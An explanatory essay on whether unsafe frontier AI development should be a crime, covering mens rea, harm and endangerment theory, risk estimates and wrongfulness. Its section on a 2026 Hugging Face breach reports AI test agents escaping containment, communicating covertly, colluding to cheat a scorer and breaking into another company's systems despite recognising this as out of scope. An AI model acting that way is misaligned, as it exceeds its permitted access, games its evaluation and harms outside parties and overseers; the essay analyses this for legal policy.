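# When Unsafe Frontier AI Development Should Be a Crime

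## What makes an act a crime rather than a regulatory violation?

Laws on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on companies before and after they release a model. The main current statutes enforce those duties with civil penalties, which a company pays to the state without a criminal conviction. Some legislators, prosecutors and scholars want to make certain practices crimes, punishable by prison. To judge that proposal, readers need to know what a crime is and how it differs from a regulatory violation. The state responds to a regulatory violation, which is a breach of a rule, with an official order, a civil penalty or the loss of a permission.

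A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of such systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts five to ten American firms that produce them. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies and whether its safeguards work. Deployment means putting a model to use. It is external when the company releases the model to others and internal when the company's own staff use it, for instance to write software or speed up AI research. A model deployed internally can therefore do consequential work before any customer sees it.

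Legislators usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 mathematical operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this number is a poor proxy for danger, because newer models gain much of their ability from computation they perform while answering a question. OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. An unclear boundary is a more serious defect in a law that sends people to prison than in one that imposes fines, because people need to know beforehand whether the prohibition covers them.

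Suppose a statute requires developers to test every frontier model, before deployment, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and one company deploys a model without running the test. If the statute provides only for a civil penalty, the regulator issues a penalty notice, the company pays or contests it, and the matter ends there. What would change if skipping the test were a crime?

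### What a conviction adds

Henry Hart argued in *The Aims of the Criminal Law* (1958) that a crime is conduct that will incur "a formal and solemn pronouncement of the moral condemnation of the community". In his view, a fine or a prison term becomes punishment because that condemnation comes before it, which is why a convicted person whose sentence a judge suspends has still been punished. Hart rejected three other ways to distinguish crimes. Injury to society doesn't set them apart, because broken contracts and traffic accidents also injure society. Prosecution by public officials doesn't either, because officials also bring civil suits. Nor do unpleasant consequences, because states had once imprisoned debtors, and still locked up uncooperative witnesses, without convicting either of anything.

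Hart conceded in a footnote that the definition does not fit many modern regulatory statutes, under which courts convict people who had no reason to suspect that they were doing wrong. So the definition is partly a description of the law and partly a demand that legislators call only blameworthy acts crimes.

The possibility of prison also separates a crime from a regulatory violation. Many American states drew on the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, completed in 1962. Open Casebook's *Introduction to Element Analysis & Interpreting Statutes* reprints the Code's rule that an offence is a crime if the law authorizes imprisonment for it. An offence that carries only a fine is a "violation", which is not a crime and does not bring the legal disadvantages of a criminal conviction. A company cannot go to prison, so the threat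 of prison applies only to the people who work for it, and which of them should be held responsible is a separate question.

A criminal conviction also requires stronger proof. In an ordinary civil case, a party must show only that its claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court explained in *In the Matter of Samuel Winship, Appellant* (1970) that the criminal standard is higher because a convicted defendant may lose their liberty and will certainly be stigmatized. In the running example, evidence that the company probably never ran the test could be enough for a regulator to collect a civil penalty, but it should not be enough for a conviction.

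Finally, the accused has stronger rights in a criminal case. Koss (2021), in *Criminal Punishments and Civil Remedies*, a briefing for Wisconsin's legislators, lists the American rights that depend on whether a penalty is criminal. They include the bar on punishing someone twice for the same offence (double jeopardy), the bar on punishment under a law passed after the act (an *ex post facto* law), the right against self-incrimination, and the right to have a jury find any fact that increases the sentence. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone facing a criminal charge the presumption of innocence, time to prepare a defence, a free lawyer if they cannot pay and justice requires it, and the chance to question witnesses.

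### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Most crimes have two parts, a forbidden act and a culpable state of mind. Lawyers call the second part *mens rea*.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act can serve on its own as the act a crime requires only if the law defining the offence expressly makes it sufficient, or if another law imposes a duty to do the thing omitted. A company that fails to test a model therefore commits no offence of omission unless a statute requires testing. Drafters can also avoid this problem by making it a crime to deploy a model without having tested it. The prohibited act is then the deployment, and the lack of testing is a circumstance of that act.

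The mental part of a crime comes in levels. The highest is intention, which the Code calls purpose and which means that the person's conscious object is to engage in the conduct or to cause the result. An executive who orders staff to skip the test because a bad score would delay the launch acts with purpose. An executive who has nothing against testing but signs the release after reading that the test has not been run acts with knowledge. The Code also treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the opposite, so telling the evaluation team to stop sending reports is a poor defence. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, describes a similar doctrine of willful blindness, which covers people who deliberately avoid learning incriminating facts.

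Recklessness, the next level down, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do. A reckless executive has heard that the evaluation team ran out of time, suspects that the test was never finished, and signs without asking. A negligent executive doesn't think about the test but should. The Code again requires a gross departure, this time from the care a reasonable person would take, so everyday carelessness that would lose a civil lawsuit may not be enough. Strict liability, the lowest level, requires no fault. An executive commits the offence even if they made every check a careful person would make and believed the test was complete because the testing software had crashed but reported that it finished.

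An offence usually has several elements, and the required state of mind can differ from one to the next. Someone who deploys a model may know that it is untested but sincerely believe that it is harmless. That person would be guilty of knowingly deploying an untested model, but not of knowingly endangering the public. Drafters therefore determine whether such a person is guilty when they choose the elements of the offence.

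If a statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, so an executive who knows that the test did not happen is guilty even if they have never heard of the statute requiring it. But the Code allows a defence for someone who reasonably relied on an official interpretation, for example if the responsible agency had told the company that its model fell outside the rule. According to Just Security, some federal regulatory offences, including certain copyright and export control offences, also require that the accused acted "willfully", meaning that they knew the conduct was unlawful.

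Two cases in the same guide illustrate how much awareness recklessness requires. After a fire in the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide, arguing that executives had known of the flaw and accepted the danger to save money. The jury acquitted. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder and lesser charges after her dogs killed a neighbour, and the murder charge led to a long dispute on appeal over how much risk she had to be aware of. The evidence included roughly thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings that the dogs were dangerous. For an AI developer, the equivalent of those warnings would often be its own test results. A company that never runs the test has fewer warnings on file, which makes recklessness about the danger harder to prove. This is one reason to consider an offence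 of failing to run the test.

Criminal law is closest to regulation when it imposes strict liability, which many lawyers dislike using for real crimes. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-213* says the law should not impose sanctions that carry moral condemnation, such as imprisonment, without at least negligence. Hart likewise objected that a sanction that implies blame is misused on the blameless. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14294*, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (2025), complains that probably nobody knows how many crimes the 175,000 pages of federal regulations contain. It directs agencies to consider civil enforcement for strict liability offences and to state the *mens rea* for any rule that prosecutors may enforce. A legislature can still create a strict liability crime if it makes its intention plain, but these objections suggest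 that a civil penalty is the natural response for the company with the crashed software and that a conviction would need special justification.

### When the label does not settle the matter

Criminal procedure is slow and demanding, so a legislature might be tempted to punish an act without calling it a crime. Courts have had to decide when to treat such an act as a crime anyway.

The European Court of Human Rights uses three criteria to decide whether an offence is criminal, named after *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands*, a 1976 case about military discipline. The Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) lists them as the offence's classification in national law, its nature, and the severity of the penalty the person risks. If national law classifies the offence as criminal, that is decisive; if not, the judges consider the other two criteria. To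 assess the offence's nature, they look at factors such as whether the rule binds everyone or only a special group, whether it aims to punish and deter, and whether it protects interests that criminal law usually protects. To assess severity, they look at the maximum penalty the law allows. Either the second or the third criterion can be enough alone, and the judges may weigh them together if neither gives a clear answer.

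The Court has applied the criminal guarantees to penalties that most people would not call criminal, including those for traffic offences that Germany had reclassified as regulatory, a tax surcharge of 10 per cent, and penalties for breaches of competition law and for market manipulation. It declined to apply them to disciplinary proceedings against an Austrian lawyer, partly because the rules bound only members of a profession with a special status. A duty to run safety evaluations would also bind only a handful of developers, but a heavy fine for skipping one would serve to punish and deter, and the rule would exist to protect the public at large. The competition cases are therefore probably the closer analogy.

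Even so, the company would not become a convicted criminal. The Engel criteria determine only which procedural rights apply, and outside the traditional core of criminal law the Court does not always require those rights in full. Goss, in *The Engel criteria in the 21st century*, criticizes the recent case law as irrationally flexible and too deferential, so the outcome for a new kind of fine is hard to predict with much confidence.

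American courts give the legislature's label more weight. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hudson v. United States* (1997). A federal banking regulator concluded that John Hudson, who chaired two small Oklahoma banks, and two colleagues had arranged loans to third parties that were really for Hudson's benefit. The loans cost the banks almost $900,000 and contributed to their failure. The three men settled, agreeing to pay between $12,500 and $16,500 each and to stay out of banking unless regulators gave permission. When prosecutors indicted them three years later over the same transactions, the men argued that this was double jeopardy.

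The Court disagreed, applying a two-step test. Judges first ask whether the legislature meant the sanction to be civil. If it did, they treat the sanction as civil unless there is the "clearest proof" that it is so punitive in purpose or effect as to be criminal. For the second step they use seven factors from an earlier case, which Koss sets out: whether the sanction restrains the person, has historically been regarded as punishment, requires knowledge of wrongdoing, promotes retribution and deterrence, applies to behaviour that is already a crime, has some other purpose, and is excessive for that purpose. In *Hudson*, the Court found both the payments and the ban to be civil. Their deterrent effect did not make them criminal, because every civil penalty deters to some degree.

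Under *Hudson*, an American regulator could fine the company that skipped its test, and prosecutors could still charge it later over the same release. Banning an executive from the industry might also count as a civil penalty, though the analogy with banking is imperfect. The Court relied on the idea that debarment withdraws a privilege the state had granted, and nobody currently needs the state's permission to develop AI the way a bank needs a charter.

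Two justices have criticized this approach. In *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that compulsory payments to victims under a 1996 federal statute are criminal punishment, relying mainly on the statute's wording and structure. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with the result but objected that the modern tests depend largely on labels. Thomas argued that in 1798, punishment for a crime meant any coercive penalty for a public wrong. If a majority adopted that view, the ban on retroactive punishment would cover many nominally civil penalties, and could well cover a penalty for skipping a safety evaluation.

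### Four tests and three groups of candidates

A legislature may have the power to make something a crime and still be wrong to use it. The theory of criminalization has four tests for whether it should. Under the harm test, the conduct must cause serious harm or create a serious enough risk of it. Wrongfulness requires that the people who would face conviction deserve blame. Under the principle of last resort, the state should not punish if less severe measures, such as civil penalties or licensing (which forbids an activity until an authority permits it), would be enough. Enforceability requires that prosecutors could prove the offence and that prosecutions would make AI development safer.

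The practices that might pass fall into three groups:

- deploying a frontier model, externally or internally, without the safety evaluations that the law requires;
- deceiving the people who carry out safety evaluations, or hiding serious incidents from the authorities;
- building a kind of AI system that the law prohibits outright, whatever precautions the developer takes.

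## Can creating a risk of catastrophe be harm enough for a crime?

Suppose the company that skipped its biological weapons test gets lucky, and nobody misuses the model before a newer one replaces it a year later. Supporters of criminal penalties would still want to punish the company, because a law that applies only after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims. To pass the harm test, they have to explain how an act that hurt nobody can be harmful enough to be a crime.

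### Two harm principles

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may exercise power over its members against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, turned this into advice for legislators. He held that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law if the law would be effective and probably no other means would work as well without doing more damage to other values (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*). Edwards (2014), in *Harm Principles*, explains that Feinberg begins with a presumption of liberty, which the state must rebut before it may coerce anyone. Feinberg also uses "harm" narrowly, to mean a setback to someone's interests that wrongs them. A developer that loses customers to a better model suffers a setback but is not harmed in this sense.

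Mill and Feinberg both start with laws that prevent harm and then move to conduct that causes it. In *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, Duff and Marshall (2015) argue that this shift mixes two separate principles. Legislators have a reason to criminalize a type of conduct under the Harmful Conduct Principle if the conduct itself harms others, and under the Harm Prevention Principle if criminalizing it would efficiently prevent harm. A driver who speeds on an empty road harms nobody, so only the Harm Prevention Principle supports convicting them.

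The lucky AI company resembles that driver. A rule that every frontier developer must test for dangerous abilities could prevent a great deal of harm, even though many of the models would have been safe anyway. But Duff and Marshall conclude that the Harm Prevention Principle is a principle of regulation. It gives the state a reason to make the rule, but to punish anyone for breaking it, the state needs the further reason that breaking it was wrong. They also point to a provision of the *Model Penal Code* that requires courts to dismiss a prosecution if the conduct did not "actually cause or threaten" the harm the offence exists to prevent. A company that could show its untested model could not help anyone build a weapon could argue for dismissal.

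### Danger as a crime

Criminal codes already contain many offences that require no injury. Duff (2005), in *Criminalizing Endangerment*, distinguishes endangerment, which creates a risk of harm without aiming at it, from attacks, which are acts or omissions intended to harm some value or interest. Unsafe AI development is almost always endangerment, since the developers do not want a disaster.

An endangerment offence can be concrete or abstract. For a concrete offence, prosecutors must prove that the accused put people in actual danger. Italy's 2025 AI law calls for an offence of this type. For an abstract offence, prosecutors need to prove only that the accused did something of a dangerous kind. The usual example is drunk driving, where a driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even if they drove well and met no other cars.

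In the running example, a concrete offence would require evidence that the model could have helped someone make a biological weapon and that its safeguards would not have stopped them. The company never ran the test, so that evidence would not exist at the time of deployment. Investigators could run the test later, which they cannot do for drunk driving because alcohol leaves the blood within hours. They would still have to show that people who might misuse the model had access to it. An abstract offence would require none of this proof, but courts would convict some companies whose models were harmless.

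Philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk already harms them. Claire Finkelstein argues that it does, because a low chance of injury is part of what makes a person's life go well, so raising that chance makes the person worse off. One objection is that a person who never learns of the danger and never suffers from it seems to have lost nothing. John Oberdiek's answer is that imposing a risk takes away a person's safe options, regardless of how the person feels. If someone hides a trap on a path, walkers can no longer take that path safely, even if they all happen to go another way. This account fits a pandemic well, since people who wanted to avoid the danger would have nowhere safe to go.

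Risk is also difficult to define. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that treating risks as probabilities fits some endangerment offences but cannot account for most of them, including those based on the *Model Penal Code*. For example, someone might aim a gun at a stranger and pull the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded. If it is empty, anyone who knew all the facts would have put the chance of death at zero. Similarly, an untested model either can help with a weapon or cannot. Calling its deployment risky describes what the developer had reason to believe, so a drafter has to specify whose information counts.

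Legislators do not need to settle whether risk is a harm, because the Harm Prevention Principle can support endangerment offences either way. If Finkelstein or Oberdiek is right, even the Harmful Conduct Principle can support them. The disagreement matters more for how severe the offence should be. If exposing people to danger harms them, a company that endangers millions has done something worse than break a useful rule.

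### When the injury depends on someone else's choice

An AI model will usually contribute to a biological attack only if a person decides to carry one out. Andreas von Hirsch, a theorist of punishment, counts injuries of this kind among what he calls remote harms, and asks when it is fair to hold one person responsible for another's later choice. He answers that, in general, the first person must have been involved in that choice, for example by encouraging it. A shop that sells kitchen knives does not share the guilt of a customer who stabs someone.

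Developers can make the same argument, since they forbid the use of their models for weapons and most of them train the models to refuse. But the comparison with the shop is weak in two ways. First, everyone knows what a knife can do, while a new model's abilities may be unknown until someone tests it, and the developer is in by far the best position to find out. Second, the law requires people who keep explosives or dangerous pathogens to control them, because a thief might misuse them. Holding a developer responsible for carelessness in such a duty still leaves the later criminal responsible for the attack.

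If drafters count remote harms, they need to limit which ones. *The Limits of the Harm Principle* (2010) warns that defenders of the principle often justify a prohibition by pointing to indirect harms such as fear and anxiety, and that the principle then stops limiting anything. Many people fear AI, and if that fear counted as the relevant harm, a legislature could criminalize nearly any publicized AI research, however safe. The case for an offence should therefore rest on the deaths or damage that the conduct makes more likely.

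### What the numbers can and cannot settle

Feinberg's rule for risky conduct is to weigh its danger against its value. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify a prohibition, and vice versa. The more valuable the conduct is to the actor and to others, the more risk it is reasonable to accept. Feinberg gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine gravity and probability is to multiply them.

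Suppose, for illustration, that deploying an untested model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which amounts to 100 expected deaths. Suppose also that one drunk trip carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing one person, which amounts to 0.00001 expected deaths. On these assumptions, the deployment carries as many expected deaths as ten million drunk trips. If the state may imprison a drunk driver who got home safely, it seems odd to say that the deployment is not harmful enough to be a crime.

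The result depends heavily on the first probability, as the table shows.

| Chance of a million deaths | Expected deaths | Equivalent number of drunk trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001 | 1 |

Even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a billion, the deployment causes a hundred times as many expected deaths as a drunk-driving trip. Yet nobody can reliably distinguish a 1 in a billion chance of an AI catastrophe from no chance at all. If the law considered only expected deaths, anyone whose work could conceivably lead to disaster would risk becoming a criminal.

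Feinberg's rule avoids this by also counting the benefits. Driving drunk has little value, since the driver could take a taxi. Suppose the model would speed up medical research enough to save 300 lives in its first year. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, deployment causes 100 expected deaths and does more good than harm. At 1 in 1,000, it causes 1,000 expected deaths, which outweigh the lives saved. A tenfold change in the estimate reverses the answer, and informed people disagree about such probabilities by more than that.

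But an offence of skipping a test only requires the company to test before deploying, so the relevant comparison is between deploying now and deploying after the test. Suppose the test takes two weeks and would lead the company to fix problems that account for half the risk. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, skipping the test adds 50 expected deaths, while waiting two weeks would lose about 12 of the 300 lives. The test is clearly worth running, even though deploying the untested model would have been better than never deploying it. This makes a testing offence easier to justify than a ban, but the justification still depends on the risk estimate. At 1 in a million, skipping the test would add only half an expected death, so the delay would do more harm than the test prevented.

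This arithmetic leaves out how far to trust the estimate and who bears the risk. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that even when experts give exact probabilities, the real issue for everyone else may be uncertainty about whether the experts are right. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, examined civil liability through reciprocity, which compares the risks that people impose on each other. Drivers endanger one another to a similar degree, but most people impose no comparable risk on an AI developer, which is a reason to be stricter than the totals alone would suggest.

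### What happened to Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI developer's lapse harmed another company. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The most detailed outside account of the attack is METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their investigators found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways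 to cheat the automated scorer. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find information about the scorer. According to the investigators, the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It also reported the intrusion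 to law enforcement. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident. None of these documents mentions a physical injury.

OpenAI had taken precautions. It ran the test in an environment without direct internet access, limited the agents' network connections and had monitoring tools that raised alerts. But it had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial models have, to measure what the models could do at their most capable. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

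OpenAI had also received warnings. In late May an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and getting internet access that the company had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and investigators traced it to the same type of test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut down the service, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents that would attack Hugging Face gained internet access the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI detected the new activity only on 19 July, after the intrusion was over, and connected it to Hugging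 Face on 20 July. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The independent investigation does not settle how much blame OpenAI deserves. Three investigators spent a total of six days on its premises, looking mainly at the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the company's earlier incidents in training, its own inquiry or its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The account of what staff knew, and when, therefore comes mostly from the company.

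Officials have started to investigate OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported a Senate investigation led by the Republican Josh Hawley, and *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless". *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that the state's Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said publicly that the company believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That does not contradict Hawley, since a person can be reckless without wishing anyone harm.

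Some of the harm in this incident can be shown without any theory of risk. Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to rebuild part of its systems. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) observes that a human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, and proposes a new corporate offence to cover such cases. Von Hirsch's worry about later choices is also weaker here, because no independent person stood between OpenAI's test and the intrusion. The agents cannot be guilty of anything in law, so the company's own conduct is the obvious place to look for responsibility.

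The incident is more limited as evidence about catastrophe. It shows that agents can escape a test environment, cooperate on a large scale and attack outsiders without being told to, while their developer fails to notice for days. It was probably not a freak event. Slabe reports that Anthropic later reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and that Meta made a similar disclosure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. But mass death is a far greater harm than stolen code, and the incident provides little evidence about whether such escapes could lead to it.

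The incident also complicates the case for mandatory testing. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the damage happened during an evaluation of dangerous abilities. A law that only required companies to run such evaluations would not have prevented it. To reduce this kind of harm, the law would have to cover how companies contain and monitor their models during tests.

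### A crime of endangering humanity

The most ambitious proposal comes from McKinnon (2017), who argues in *Endangering Humanity* for a new international crime called postericide, defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". The forbidden act is creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out the species if it continued. Nobody would have to die before a prosecution. Her hypothetical cases include a president who ignores climate science and wrecks an international agreement to limit warming, and a company that artificially cools the planet, then collapses, causing temperatures to rise sharply.

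McKinnon argues that people living close to extinction would lose their security, meaning reliable access to the things they need to live, now and in the future. Her argument does not rely on extinction being bad for the universe or for the progress of knowledge. International criminal law already protects people from massive violations of their basic rights, and she thinks it should also protect the security on which those rights depend. One objection is that postericide threatens everyone alike, while on Larry May's theory crimes against humanity target people as members of a particular group. McKinnon replies that this group requirement is the weakest part of May's theory. She prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's view, on which widespread or systematic violations of basic rights are enough.

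She compares postericide with drunk driving, where prosecutors need to prove only that the driver engaged in a dangerous type of conduct. The comparison doesn't really work, because postericide has no equivalent of the alcohol limit, which legislators set using statistics on fatal crashes and police can measure. Postericide forbids creating an extinction mechanism, so prosecutors would have to prove the very danger that an abstract offence is supposed to spare them from proving. A developer would also struggle to know beforehand whether its project was covered.

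McKinnon accepts that nobody can put a precise probability on most such dangers. She adopts a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that beyond a minimal level of likelihood, people should ignore probabilities if the possible loss is massive and the burden of preventing it is not excessive. To reach that level, a danger must have a well-understood mechanism, and the conditions for it must be accumulating. Climate change fits this description, but AI fits it badly, and McKinnon herself lists AI among the technological dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory. The Hugging Face incident has added evidence about how developers lose control of agents, but the later steps to near extinction remain speculative.

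McKinnon acknowledges the legal obstacles. International courts try individuals, but states and large companies would commit most postericide. International law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, and on her account its existing offences all require intention. She also concedes that a new crime could weaken fragile international courts, or increase the danger by driving powerful people to hide what they are doing. Concealment is a serious worry for AI, because outsiders learned of OpenAI's earlier warnings largely from OpenAI. Postericide would also not cover most of what legislators fear. A pandemic that killed a million people, for example, would be among the worst disasters in modern history but would not bring humanity anywhere near extinction.

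### What sceptics get right

The best argument against treating catastrophic AI risk as a crime is about evidence, and it does not depend on the technology being weak. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because millions of crashes have happened, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike because they understand orbits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither kind of support and are therefore personal judgements expressed as numbers. Such a judgement may be a reason to fund research, but it is a poor reason to imprison someone, especially when equally informed people think the true figure is a thousand times lower.

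Opponents of such a crime can add that people have imagined catastrophes before. McKinnon's own list includes experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which has operated since 2008 without causing a catastrophe. If a small chance of an enormous loss were enough for a crime, prosecutors could have charged its physicists. People can also stop a disaster before it happens. In July, Hugging Face detected the intruders and removed them before it knew where they came from. Finally, delay also harms people, because a treatment that arrives a year late cannot help those who die in the meantime.

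These arguments are strong against postericide and any other offence whose justification depends on a particular probability of extinction, but weaker against a duty to take an inexpensive precaution. A sceptic who thinks the chance of a million deaths is negligible can still accept that a model might help someone poison a few hundred people, or that escaped agents might disable a hospital's computers. There is much better evidence for dangers of that size, including the July incident. The lack of data also supports testing to some extent, because a company that declines to test helps keep the risk unknown.

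A legislature could respond by naming the specific dangers that count as harm, such as serious help with a biological weapon or loss of control over agents that can attack other people's systems, and by requiring evidence that each is a realistic possibility for the models the law covers. That would exclude the collider and most ordinary software. But the law could not then punish developers for dangers that nobody can yet describe, which some supporters of criminal penalties consider the most important.

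## Which development practices are wrong enough to be punished?

Suppose a developer runs every test the law requires, pays outside experts to repeat them, and fixes the problems they find. A year after release, someone finds a way around the safeguards that nobody had thought of and uses the model to poison a town's water. The harm is terrible, but it would be strange to send anyone at the company to prison for it. A conviction is a public condemnation, as Hart argued, and these people did nothing that deserves one. Harm is therefore not enough to justify a conviction. The state has to show that the conduct was wrong and that the person on trial is culpable, meaning that they deserve blame for it.

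### Why a crime should be a wrong

Most philosophers of criminal law accept this requirement but disagree about how far wrongness counts in favor of criminalization. Duff, in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*, distinguishes a negative claim, that the state may criminalize conduct only if it is wrong, from a positive claim, that the wrongness of conduct is itself a reason to criminalize it. Michael Moore holds an ambitious form of the positive view. He thinks criminal law exists to give wrongdoers the punishment they deserve, so every moral wrong is in principle a candidate for criminalization, although other considerations rule out many of them. Duff limits the candidates to public wrongs, for which people should have to answer to their fellow citizens as a whole.

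Suppose a chief executive promises computing power to the company's safety team and then gives it to the product team. Moore would see the broken promise by itself as a reason to involve the criminal law, though probably a weak one. Duff would ask whether the broken promise concerned anyone outside the company. It might if the safety team needed the computing power to check a model that the public was about to use.

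Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch base the wrongfulness requirement on honesty. Because a criminal court labels people as wrongdoers, they argue, "the state should get it right" (quoted in Cornford, *Rethinking the Wrongness Constraint on Criminalisation*, 2017). In *Overcriminalization* (2008), a book about the growth of American criminal law, Douglas Husak makes wrongfulness one of several limits on what can be a crime. There are seven, according to the review *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?* Husak derives four from criminal law itself: the law must aim at a nontrivial harm or evil, the conduct must be wrongful, the offender must deserve the punishment, and the burden of proof lies with those who want the new crime. The other three require the law to serve a substantial state interest, advance it directly, and go no further than necessary.

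In *Overcriminalization*, another review of Husak's book, Gardner doubts that the wrongfulness limit would restrain any legislator. He argues that breaking a morally acceptable law is wrong, so the limit depends on whether the law is acceptable, which needs a separate argument. He would rather ask whether the law actually prevents harm in proportion to the burdens it imposes. Gardner is right that nobody can judge a breach without first judging the rule. But some people break good rules blamelessly, like the executive in the earlier example whose testing software crashed and reported that it had finished. Asking only whether the rule prevents harm would not protect that executive.

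Cornford is the most direct critic. He accepts that the state has strong reasons not to criminalize innocent conduct, because this exposes people to undeserved punishment, coerces them and spreads a falsehood about them. But he argues that other reasons can outweigh these. If they could not, no criminal law would be permissible, since courts sometimes convict the innocent and every general rule covers some cases its drafters did not have in mind. His main example is England's fixed age of consent, which protects children from exploitation but also criminalizes some relationships that are not exploitative.

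A computing threshold for frontier models would have the same defect, because it would cover some harmless models. If Cornford is right, that alone does not rule out a criminal offence, but the legislature would need a reason strong enough to justify convicting people who had done nothing wrong. The convenience of a clear number is a weak reason if drafters can exclude most of those people by adding an element such as recklessness.

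### When only a rule makes the conduct wrong

Murder is wrong whether or not a law forbids it, so lawyers call it *malum in se*. A *malum prohibitum* is wrong, if at all, because the law forbids it. Skipping a safety evaluation has elements of both. A company that sees signs that its model can design pathogens, and releases it without checking, acts wrongly whatever the law says. But a statute might also require a particular test from an approved list, and failing to run that specific test would be wrong, if at all, because the law requires it. Stuart Green notes in *Conceptual Utility of Malum Prohibitum* (2015) that *mala prohibita* have always troubled retributivists, who think the state should punish only blameworthy conduct.

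Lee and Sarch, in *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, illustrate the problem with Rhea, a fictional chemist with decades of experience. Her company must dispose of a new kind of waste that causes burns and cancer if mishandled. Rhea neutralizes it by a method that exceeds industry standards, but she despises paperwork and never applies for the permit that American law requires. She could be imprisoned for up to five years and fined up to $50,000 a day. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its engineers skipped the test for biological weapons that the statute prescribes and ran a more demanding one instead.

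Duff (2020) thinks legislators can fairly create such a crime in two stages, which *Legal Obligation and the Criminal Law* sets out for traffic rules. A legislature or regulator first makes a rule outside the criminal law. If the rule comes from a proper democratic process and is an honest attempt to serve the common good, people ought to obey it, and breaking it is wrong. The legislature can then make breaking it a crime. On this view, conduct must be wrong before the criminal law covers it, but it need not be wrong before any law does. Failing to pay a tax, for example, can be wrong only once the tax exists.

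The two stages show how breaking a rule can be wrong, but not what is wrong with Rhea's breach in particular. One answer is that the rule makes a vague duty precise. Anyone who releases a dangerous product ought to take care, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that means two days of testing or two months. The rule settles how much testing is required, much as the legal limit settles how much alcohol drivers may have in their blood.

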